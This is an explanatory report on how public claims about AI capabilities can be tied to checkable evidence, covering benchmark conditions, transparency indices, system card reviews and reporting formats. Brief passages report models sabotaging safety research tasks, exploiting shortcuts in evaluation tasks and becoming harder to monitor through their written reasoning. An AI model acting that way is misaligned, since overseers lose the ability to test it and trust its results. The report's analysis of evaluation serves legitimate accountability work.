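# Accountability in AI research: tying public claims about capabilities to checkable evidence

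## What a capability claim says and what would check it

A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do, how well it does it, or how it compares with people or other systems. The companies and research groups that train these systems make such claims in launch announcements, research papers and sales material. Customers use them to choose products, investors to decide where to put money, and regulators to judge which systems need attention. Few of these readers can test the claims. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI abilities as what economists call a credence good, because buyers cannot assess their quality directly and rely on published test scores instead.

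Checkable evidence is material that lets someone other than the claimant confirm or refute a claim. It might be the test questions, the system's answers, the scoring program, or access to the system itself. Developers often keep some or all of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) accepts that a developer may need to protect commercial secrets, personal information, or details that would help someone misuse the system, but says problems arise when those concerns become an incentive to evade scrutiny.

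### The basic terms

A model is a program that a developer trains by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the data and the developer's aims. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. A person with only API access can see the model's inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had no more than API access at the end of 2025.

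A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. A product name can refer to different things over time, because the developer can replace the model or change the instructions, tools and filters around it without telling anyone. Customers use the whole system, meaning the model and its surrounding software.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance 500 mathematics problems with known answers, where the score is the share a model gets right. A system card, also called a model card or model report, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, risks and tests. It is normally the first place to look for the evidence behind an announcement.

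### An announcement taken apart

Suppose a developer announces that model M solves 80% of benchmark B, better than human experts. The claim could be true under so many different circumstances that a reader learns little from it, even though it looks precise.

The model name in a capability claim, such as "Model M", may cover several snapshots, and the developer may have tested a different snapshot from the one it sells. The tested version may also have had a web browser, a code interpreter or instructions that staff had tuned to the benchmark. A customer who buys plain API access may get none of these.

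The word "solves" doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets or how long it can work on each task. Suppose M has a 55% chance of solving a task in one attempt, and the developer counts the task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, M fails both with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, so the published score is about 80%. A customer who runs M once per task should expect 55%. Reporting either figure is honest, but the higher one is useful only to someone who can tell which of two answers is right, and many customers can't. A developer can also raise the score by letting the model work longer on each task, and the headline figure doesn't show the extra computation.

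The 80% depends on which tasks were counted and who scored them. The developer may have run all of B or a subset, and may have dropped tasks that staff judged faulty. The scorer may have been an automatic program, another AI model, an outside group or the developer's own employees, and on open-ended tasks two scorers can disagree. An average can also hide poor results on some kinds of problem. If nine-tenths of B consists of common problems, of which M solves 88%, and one-tenth consists of rare ones, of which it solves 8%, the total is still 80%. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects real cases of this pattern. Language models that did well on standard bar exam questions often invented answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. In one medical study it covers, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases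 even when the researchers supplied the relevant symptoms. Those results come from older models, and newer ones may well do better, but a reader still can't tell from the average where a model does badly.

The meaning of "better than human experts" depends on who the experts were and how they were tested. They could have been practising specialists or graduate students from a neighbouring field, with ten minutes per task or a day, paid by the hour or by the correct answer. M's 80% might beat the average participant, the best one, or a group who could confer. If the experts averaged 70% with ten minutes per task and no reference works, while M ran for an hour with a web browser, the developer has measured a difference in working conditions as well as skill.

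Here is a version of the same announcement that an outsider could check:

> The 1 March snapshot of M, with no tools and one attempt per task, answered 400 of the 500 tasks in benchmark B correctly under the published scoring program. Twelve practising specialists, each with two hours per task and internet access, averaged 71% on the same tasks.

It is duller, and a critic could still object, for example that twelve people are too few, but the objection would at least be about something specific.

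Even this version does not establish whether M does the experts' work better than the experts, which is what most readers want to know. That takes a further argument that the tasks in B resemble the work. Dave and colleagues illustrate how benchmarks and needs can differ by simulating a market in which each benchmark and each group of customers has its own weighting of six abilities (reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent). A developer can then raise its score by improving abilities that a given customer hardly needs. They set the customers' weights by hand, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but does not estimate how large the mismatch is in practice. Brundage and colleagues had noted in 2020 that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than general ones, although people usually care more about the general ones.

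### Three questions for any claim

Disputes over capability claims are mostly about whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the tested system was the one people use, and whether an outsider can see enough to judge.

A developer can publish evidence that is easy to check but does not support its claim. For example, it could publish every answer that M gave on benchmark B, so that anyone could recount the 80%, but the tasks might still be too narrow to support the wider claim about expert work.

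A claim may also be true and backed by excellent evidence, while the records sit on the developer's servers where nobody else can read them. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a framework concerned mainly with the outputs of AI systems, separates "claim support" (whether the evidence backs the claim) from "evidence visibility" (whether a reviewer can find and inspect that evidence).

A sound, fully published test does not show that people are using the system that was tested, because the developer could sell a different one. Brundage and colleagues worried that a cloud provider might save money by running a less powerful model than it advertises, since customers have no physical access to the machines. To rule out such a switch, someone has to establish a chain of custody, an unbroken and checkable link between the system that evaluators tested and the system in use.

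### Disclosure, reproducibility, verification and accountability

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Disclosure means the developer publishes information, though how much varies a lot. Brundage and colleagues reported in 2026 that system cards often omit details of method and sometimes mention outside evaluators' work without naming the evaluators. Even when a developer publishes a lot of information, readers have to take its word unless somebody checks what it published.

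Reproducibility means that someone else can run the test and get the same result. Brundage and colleagues (2020) distinguished a narrow sense of the word from a broad one. In the narrow sense, which researchers sometimes call repeatability, the same starting conditions give the same result, while in the broad sense, a reported improvement carries over to other settings and implementations. An outsider who runs the same scoring program on the same snapshot of M and gets 80% has repeated the result. If M's training data had included the answers to benchmark B, the outsider would still get 80%, but would have repeated the developer's mistake. A fresh set of tasks of the same kind would be a harder test. If a model is only available through an API, either test is possible only while the developer keeps that snapshot running.

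Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. They distinguish it from evaluation, which covers any measurement of a system's properties. An outside group that tests M under its own conditions and gets 74% has evaluated the model, but has neither confirmed nor refuted the developer's 80%. To verify that figure, the group would have to match the original conditions or inspect the original records. An auditor can also verify a claim by reading confidential test logs and publishing only a conclusion, but readers then have to trust the auditor.

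Accountability also needs a consequence for being wrong. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) makes this point explicitly in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). The report describes how documentation, disclosure and access support independent evaluations, which in turn help bring consequences for developers who impose unacceptable risks or make unfounded claims. Those consequences come through regulation, market pressure or legal liability. When NTIA announced the report, it said that independent evaluations should verify claims about AI systems. Accountability can still fail after successful verification, for example if a researcher shows that M actually solves 60% of benchmark B and the developer neither corrects the announcement nor loses a customer.

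Brundage and colleagues warned that making a claim verifiable does not mean anyone will verify it, since customers may care more about convenience or a familiar brand. They added that if a claim turns out to be false, the people it affects may lack the power to force a correction. They concluded that regulation would have to require developers to provide evidence for important claims.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

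*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* appears to be the first attempt to set out the whole problem systematically. It grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, and its authors came from some thirty institutions, including AI companies, universities and research institutes. Its starting complaint was that more than 80 AI organisations had published principles for responsible development, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. The paper argues that many ways of supporting a developer's claims already existed, but that nobody had yet described them well.

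Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can make more or less likely to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement. Few statements about an AI system can be proved that way. To lay out the case for a claim, Brundage and colleagues borrow the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework from aviation and nuclear safety. For Model M, the test log would be the evidence, "M outperforms experts" would be the claim, and the argument would be whatever connects the two, chiefly that the tasks in B are like the experts' work. A claim asserted without justification counts as an assumption, so the invented announcement is mostly assumption.

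They gave a competitive reason for caring about this as well as a civic one. If developers can't check each other's claims, each has reason to suspect that its rivals are cutting corners on safety or privacy, which gives it a motive to do the same.

The report describes ten mechanisms, in three groups, and the gap each would help close. Progress on the mechanisms has been uneven since then.

| Group | Mechanism | Gap in 2020 | What has followed |
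|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Outsiders cannot see enough of a developer's work to check its claims. | Outsiders have reviewed a few developers' risk assessments, but full audits of the kind that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 did not yet exist. |
| Institutions | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to find flaws, as an attacker would) | Developers overlook risks that they did not anticipate. | Red teaming is an established part of outside assessment, though its value depends on the testers' skill. |
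| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive to look for flaws and report them. | In 2026 Brundage and colleagues still pointed to bounties in software security as a lesson for AI. |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers have reason to report successes and keep quiet about failures. | The AI Incident Database, a pilot in 2020, is in use, and the 2026 authors checked their list of risks against its latest 300 entries. |
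| Software | Audit trails | Developers keep no traceable log of how they design, build and run a system. | Few outside evaluators see internal logs, and most assessments remain one-off. |
| Software | Interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) | Nobody can readily inspect the reasons for a model's output. | Anthropic and others have published research on models' inner workings, but outside evaluators rarely get access to them. |
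| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers lack common standards and skills for protecting data and models. | Some techniques were in use by 2020; new technology for showing secrets safely to auditors is still under development. |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Specialised AI chips lack the protections of ordinary ones. | Hardware can produce signed evidence of its own configuration, but audits that could rule out serious deception were not yet feasible in January 2026. |
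| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Developers have no standard way to count the computing behind a result. | On-chip checks of the computing used in training are a research direction. |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Universities cannot afford to re-run large industrial experiments. | In 2024 NTIA was still asking for legislation to establish and fund a National AI Research Resource. |

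OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, announced in its own post on the report that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

Several of the ten apply directly to Model M. An auditor could inspect the test logs, a university with enough computing power could try to replicate the result, and secure hardware could help to show which model produced it. None of these would show that benchmark B resembles the experts' work. The paper is mainly about safety, security, fairness and privacy, and test scores are a side issue. It does note, in a footnote on privacy techniques, that a benchmark gives developers an incentive to do well on that benchmark, which may differ from what the product is for.

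## What developers publish and how far it supports their claims

A developer may withhold information about how it built a model and how people use it, or it may make a definite claim about the model and publish too little evidence to support it. Researchers have measured both problems. They are worth separating because a company can keep its training data secret and still document a benchmark test well.

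### Secrecy about how companies build models

The best-known measure of secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the companies behind large general-purpose models each year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards.

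A company earns one point for each disclosure that meets a written standard. It can sometimes earn the point by saying which supplier holds the information. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

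The final average was 40.69.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team |
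| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table produce their stated average.)

The scores partly measure how much companies cooperated with the Index team. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Some of that gap arose because the companies writing their own reports included previously unpublished facts that the team could not have found. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

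Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. Eight of the 13 revealed nothing about the data's size, mix of languages or subject matter. The averages were also low for usage data (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact (29%). Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation the final training run took. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data replied that companies could begin by disclosing training computation, which they already know and could release right away (Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*).

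Developers that publish a model's weights can still leave out other information about it. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the rest, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

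Only a few of these indicators bear directly on capability claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None reported how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out that a model had seen the answers. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help to sell a product, while published risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

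### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is not like for like

The average score in 2024 was 58, and Wan and colleagues present the drop to about 41 as a reversal of earlier progress. But changes to the indicators weaken that comparison. For 2025, the team wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept only nine unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

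The group of companies also changed. In 2025, the four newcomers averaged about 22, while the nine companies that also appear in the 2024 edition averaged 49. Going by the published changes, those nine lost between five and six points on average under tougher rules, about a third of the fall in the overall average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

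Some of the decline in transparency is nonetheless real. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta described the permitted and prohibited behaviours for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and it published no technical report on Llama 4. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, while IBM and Writer scored much higher under the same rules. Stanford HAI concludes in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, since the industry's incentives do not force all companies to behave the same way.

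The Index is a poor guide to whether developers' claims are true. A company earns a point for disclosing a test result, whether or not the result is correct. All indicators have equal weight, so publishing an organisation chart counts as much as reporting the overlap between training data and test questions. The models it covers, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are also long out of date.

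### Support for the claims developers do make

Two smaller studies start from the claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mahule collected 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Mahule graded each on a three-point scale based on policy guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. On that scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest were in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

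This is a poor result, though an unsubstantiated claim isn't necessarily false, and the sample limits what we can conclude. The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. Hugging Face mostly hosts open models, and outside testers write HELM's reports. The study therefore provides little evidence about launch announcements from the largest companies, which keep their best models closed. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the main figure. This range accounts for chance in sampling, but not for the possibility that another grader would disagree about what "well supported" means. Claims from the same card also tend to share its strengths and faults, so 412 claims from 92 documents provide less information than 412 unrelated claims would.

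Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, also for ICML, covers developers that Mahule's sample mostly misses. Chaudhury asked a narrower question, whether a reader could validate a claim using only what the developer released with it. Chaudhury checked 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found about 13 of them (21%) directly verifiable. The sample is small, and Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the claims had been selected at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%.

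Chaudhury found that claims mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders had no access to the setting where the test took place. Only the last of these has much to do with secrecy, and a developer can fix ambiguous wording quickly.

### Strong test results and reassuring conclusions

In safety reports, developers make an unusual kind of capability claim, that a model *cannot* do something. Before releasing a model, large developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and then announce whether the danger is acceptable. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) and found that the conclusions mostly did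 not follow from the published results.

The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, for which the company published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one that OpenAI described as nearly saturated, meaning too easy to be informative, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That may be true, but OpenAI did not explain how it reached that conclusion from expert-level scores, or what score would have led it to a different one.

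The other companies left out the same step. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro safe on biology and published results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, but for most tests it did not explain what the threshold meant or which tests had determined this conclusion. It had earlier written that one biology test was too easy to rule out danger in Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it left this judgement out when it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test. The criticism applies less to Google DeepMind's hacking tests. AI Lab Watch accepted that the scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company again named no threshold.

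A second complaint was that the companies had not tried hard enough to get good performance out of their models. Testers call this effort "elicitation", which includes giving the model suitable tools and stopping it from quitting too early. A developer gains from a low score in a safety report, unlike in marketing, so careless safety testing errs in its favour.

AI Lab Watch gives three examples of developers reporting scores far below what their models could achieve. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the evaluation group METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Outside researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after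 allowing the model several attempts. AI Lab Watch admits that it picked these cases for effect, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. It also notes that Meta's model was not in fact dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests had not shown it.

### What developers changed afterwards

Developers changed their argument within months. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They now relied on safeguards instead, mainly filters that block harmful answers and security measures that stop thieves from copying the weights. It is hard to know whether the criticism contributed to this change, because the models were also becoming more capable.

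A claim that safeguards work needs different evidence, such as how often a determined attacker gets past a filter and whether the filter is always on. OpenAI and Anthropic outlined their filters and published test results. Google DeepMind revealed almost nothing about its own, and xAI mentioned "filters" without describing them.

Anthropic has since gone further towards explaining its reasoning, and now publishes a separate Risk Report. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition sets out the models' abilities and behaviour, the precautions and the remaining level of danger for each type of risk. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites that report and attributes one of its risk judgements to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. This is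 much closer to what AI Lab Watch wanted. However, the public version is redacted, so readers can follow the argument but can't always see the evidence for it.

Developers have also begun to publish results on how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, which their system cards used to omit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed. OpenAI was the first to report, as part of a normal model release, how much a monitor gains from seeing that reasoning. It later reported an unwelcome result about its own flagship, a notable decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish figures too, but Anthropic defines and measures the key concepts differently, which makes it hard to compare the companies. The audit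 relies on scores by two of its authors, and outside researchers advised them but did not independently check the scores. Reporting formats such as STREAM, covered in the next section, are meant to address the lack of common standards.

### A close reading of one system card

The most detailed outside review of a recent system card comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. CAISS reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings.

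Outsiders could not repeat several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private scoring methods. Others needed very large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic did not offer through its public API. A laboratory with enough money could cover the computing costs but still could not use the private scoring methods. When CAISS published its analysis, outsiders could not even have tried to repeat the results, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

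Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a small example of the same difficulty. It included results from the company's own modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines many benchmarks, so a reader who looked up the public figure would have been checking a different number. A day later Anthropic changed the name it used for its version so that readers would not mistake it for the public leaderboard.

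CAISS ran no tests of its own. It assessed what the documentation makes possible, so its finding is not evidence that any of Anthropic's scores were wrong.

The CAISS team found similar obstacles in the OpenAI and Google cards, but judged that Anthropic gave more information on how its models compared with competitors' and on contamination, where a model has seen test material in training. They also noticed that Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contaminated training data.

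Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test it. The card also recorded weaker resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and poorer handling of self-harm. Simula's researchers said the card gave these results little prominence and put them under a reassuring headline. They called this the clearest case of the card making the model look better than the evidence did.

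They also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Customers may therefore get worse performance than the published scores suggest, a problem covered in the later section "Whether the tested system is the one people use". Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised its account of its safeguards on the development of frontier language models. It also corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Such errors are minor, and the fact that someone could find and fix them is a reason to publish this kind of detail.

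### What the reasons for secrecy cover

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists trade secrets, privacy and security as the common justifications for limiting outsiders' access. When companies dealt with the Transparency Index, they had to apply such reasons to particular facts, which makes the reasons easier to judge. Anthropic gave the same stock reply for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google withheld information on 30 indicators and often explained why.

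Google has a sound reason to keep the details of how it trains its models private. Wan and colleagues quote its argument that a figure for training computation may look harmless on its own, but a competitor who also knows the model's size, its architecture and the outline of its training data could work out how Google built it. Google added that the same combination might help attackers reverse-engineer the system. This reasoning doesn't apply to how many attempts the model had at each benchmark question, who marked the answers, or how long the human experts had, which readers need to know to interpret a score. Internal testing software is a harder case, since it may contain know-how that also goes into products. A developer in that position could keep the software private and publish a second score from a setup that anyone can use.

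IBM and Writer show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM published the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, about $10 million, and broke it down by stage. Writer scored 72 without releasing the weights of its flagship model. But both sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask what they are buying, and neither is competing to build the most capable model. Their example doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google could be as open with little harm to their business.

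The risk of misuse is the best reason for withholding the content of dangerous tests. Nobody should publish a model's correct answers on how to make a pathogen, or the exact wording that got past a filter. A developer might also want to withhold a breakdown of which steps in making a pathogen the model is good at. But developers can safely publish the number of questions, the human experts' scores, and the result that would have made the company call the model unsafe. AI Lab Watch asked for the last of these, and thought that explaining how to interpret the results "should be easy". The risk of misuse also doesn't explain missing details about a mathematics or customer-service benchmark.

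Security is a reason to withhold the weights and the details of the systems that guard them, but companies seem able to outline their precautions without harm. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their weights to earn the point. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security when refusing to answer other questions. Google also worried that describing its training data would help people plant harmful material in it. That concern justifies being vague about the data's sources, but hardly about its total amount.

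A company can usually publish totals without violating the privacy of individual conversations. Anthropic, for example, has released findings from a million consumer conversations. But no company in the Index gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model.

Companies are less likely to mention the fear of being sued, but Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases give developers a motive to say little about training data. That motive is understandable, but it isn't a reason to withhold everything. A developer could report what share of a benchmark's questions appeared in its training data without naming any books, but none in the 2025 Index did.

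A developer with good grounds for withholding something can still disclose that it is doing so. Under the standard in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the developer should list what it is withholding, justify it, describe how it makes up for the loss and how someone could get access, and state when it will reconsider. Such a list would at least let readers distinguish deliberate withholding from oversight. Anthropic's stock reply to the Index would not meet this standard, because it includes a reason but no route to access and no condition for changing course.

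### Why more disclosure may change nothing

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that new disclosure rules may achieve little, and they describe three fallacies behind the hope that such rules will work. The paper is about training data, but much of its reasoning also applies to capability claims.

A "specification gap" exists when a rule requires information that cannot serve the rule's purpose. For example, California's AB 2013, a law on training data, requires developers to post summaries of the datasets they used. A summary doesn't tell people whether their own name is in the data. To find out, they would need a way to ask about a particular document and get a yes or no.

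Claims about benchmark contamination are also hard to check. A developer can say that it removed test questions from its training data, but to verify this, outsiders need a way to ask whether a given question is in the data, and someone has to inspect the data itself before they can trust the reply. A search for exact wording would miss paraphrases and translations. The model's behaviour is not conclusive either, because language models can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it.

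An enforcement gap exists when a rule requires disclosure but violators are unlikely to be caught. Advocates of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well those labels work in the United States. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These figures are old, and weak enforcement isn't inevitable, since Mexico appears to enforce its rules more strictly. But measuring the vitamin C in a carton of juice is much easier than confirming what went into a model.

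AB 2013 has the same weakness. It names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, compared with up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching transparency duties under the EU's AI Act. A truthful disclosure could also give a copyright holder evidence. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might rationally prefer to break the law and risk the fine.

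Even accurate, well-enforced disclosure may not change anyone's behavior, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may get more information than they can take in. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, yet predatory lending persists. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card is 319 pages long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, a blogger who regularly reads these documents reports skipping parts of the card.

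Companies can also comply with a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring it is less risky for manufacturers than leaving it out. A developer could similarly fill a system card with warnings that cover every possible failure but are too vague to help anyone predict one.

Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else. The CAISS review is a fair example, because it drew attention to worrying results that were already in Anthropic's card. But readers also need a better alternative. A customer who disliked what CAISS found and considered switching to OpenAI would have found comparable regressions in the documentation for GPT-5.5.

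## Reporting formats that attach evidence to each claim

A long system card can contain the evidence for every sentence in a launch announcement without showing which test supports which sentence, or why the developer thought that test was enough. Several groups have proposed formats that would record the connection between claims and evidence. The most thorough is a written argument for a single claim, and the simplest is a database entry for a single score.

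### Writing the argument out

Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants have to persuade regulators that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Many do this with a safety case, a document that breaks one main claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and explains the reasoning that connects them. The Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework that Brundage and colleagues borrowed in 2020 is one way to write a safety case.

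Suppose the developer of Model M announces that M cannot break into a company's computer network unaided. Its testers built 20 simulated networks and gave M five attempts at each, and M failed all 100 times. Laid out as a structured argument, the claim looks like this:

- Top claim: the 1 March snapshot of M cannot break into a typical company network without human help.
  - M failed the tests. Evidence: logs of all 100 attempts.
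  - The simulated networks were no harder to break into than real ones. Evidence: a written comparison by five security specialists.
  - M was trying to succeed. Evidence: reviewers' notes on the reasoning M wrote during the attempts.
  - The testers gave M the tools, time and instructions it needed to do its best. Evidence: none.
  - Reasoning: a model that does its best at tasks no harder than the real one, and always fails, cannot do the real one.

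In ordinary prose, the developer could have written "M failed all 100 attempts and therefore lacks this ability", and few readers would have noticed that evidence was missing. In this format, the missing evidence leaves an empty line under the sub-claim about tools and time. That sub-claim is also a likely place for the argument to fail, since AI Lab Watch found developers reporting scores far below what outsiders got from the same models.

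OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If M's results followed the same pattern, its developer could say only that M failed within a certain budget.

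The word "cannot" also relies on an unstated premise. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt would fail 100 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so M's record doesn't firmly rule out a 3% chance. An attacker who let such a model try another 100 times would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The developer therefore also needs to show that a company would notice and stop an attacker well before the hundredth attempt. That may well be true, but testing M can't establish it because it is a claim about companies.

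OpenAI's playbook matches types of claim to types of test. To estimate what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest realistic setup, including the supporting software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a long task. To show that one model outperforms another, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either the same supporting software or a set of options chosen in advance. To show that safeguards hold, evaluators should attack the safeguards as a capable adversary would and report how much effort they spent.

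Evaluators also need to check that successes were real. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR found that the model had sometimes exploited shortcuts in the tasks, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's advice is for outside evaluators, but the same rules would suit its own launch announcements.

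A structured argument shows only the premises its writers thought to include. If M could get into a network by a route the testers never considered, no empty line would mark the omission. A developer can also put weak evidence under every heading, and the tidy layout may make it look stronger than it is. The format mainly helps critics, who can say exactly which step they reject.

### STREAM, a checklist for reports on dangerous abilities

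Writing a full argument for every test takes time, and developers write system cards in a hurry. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, instead offer a checklist of 28 criteria. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies to develop it.

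| Part of the checklist | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the answers were marked, and how reliable the marking was |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
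| Model performance | 3 | Suitable summary scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the researchers obtained them, or another comparison with a reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its basis, what would have overturned it, the time allowed for interpreting results, expected progress, and any notable disagreements |

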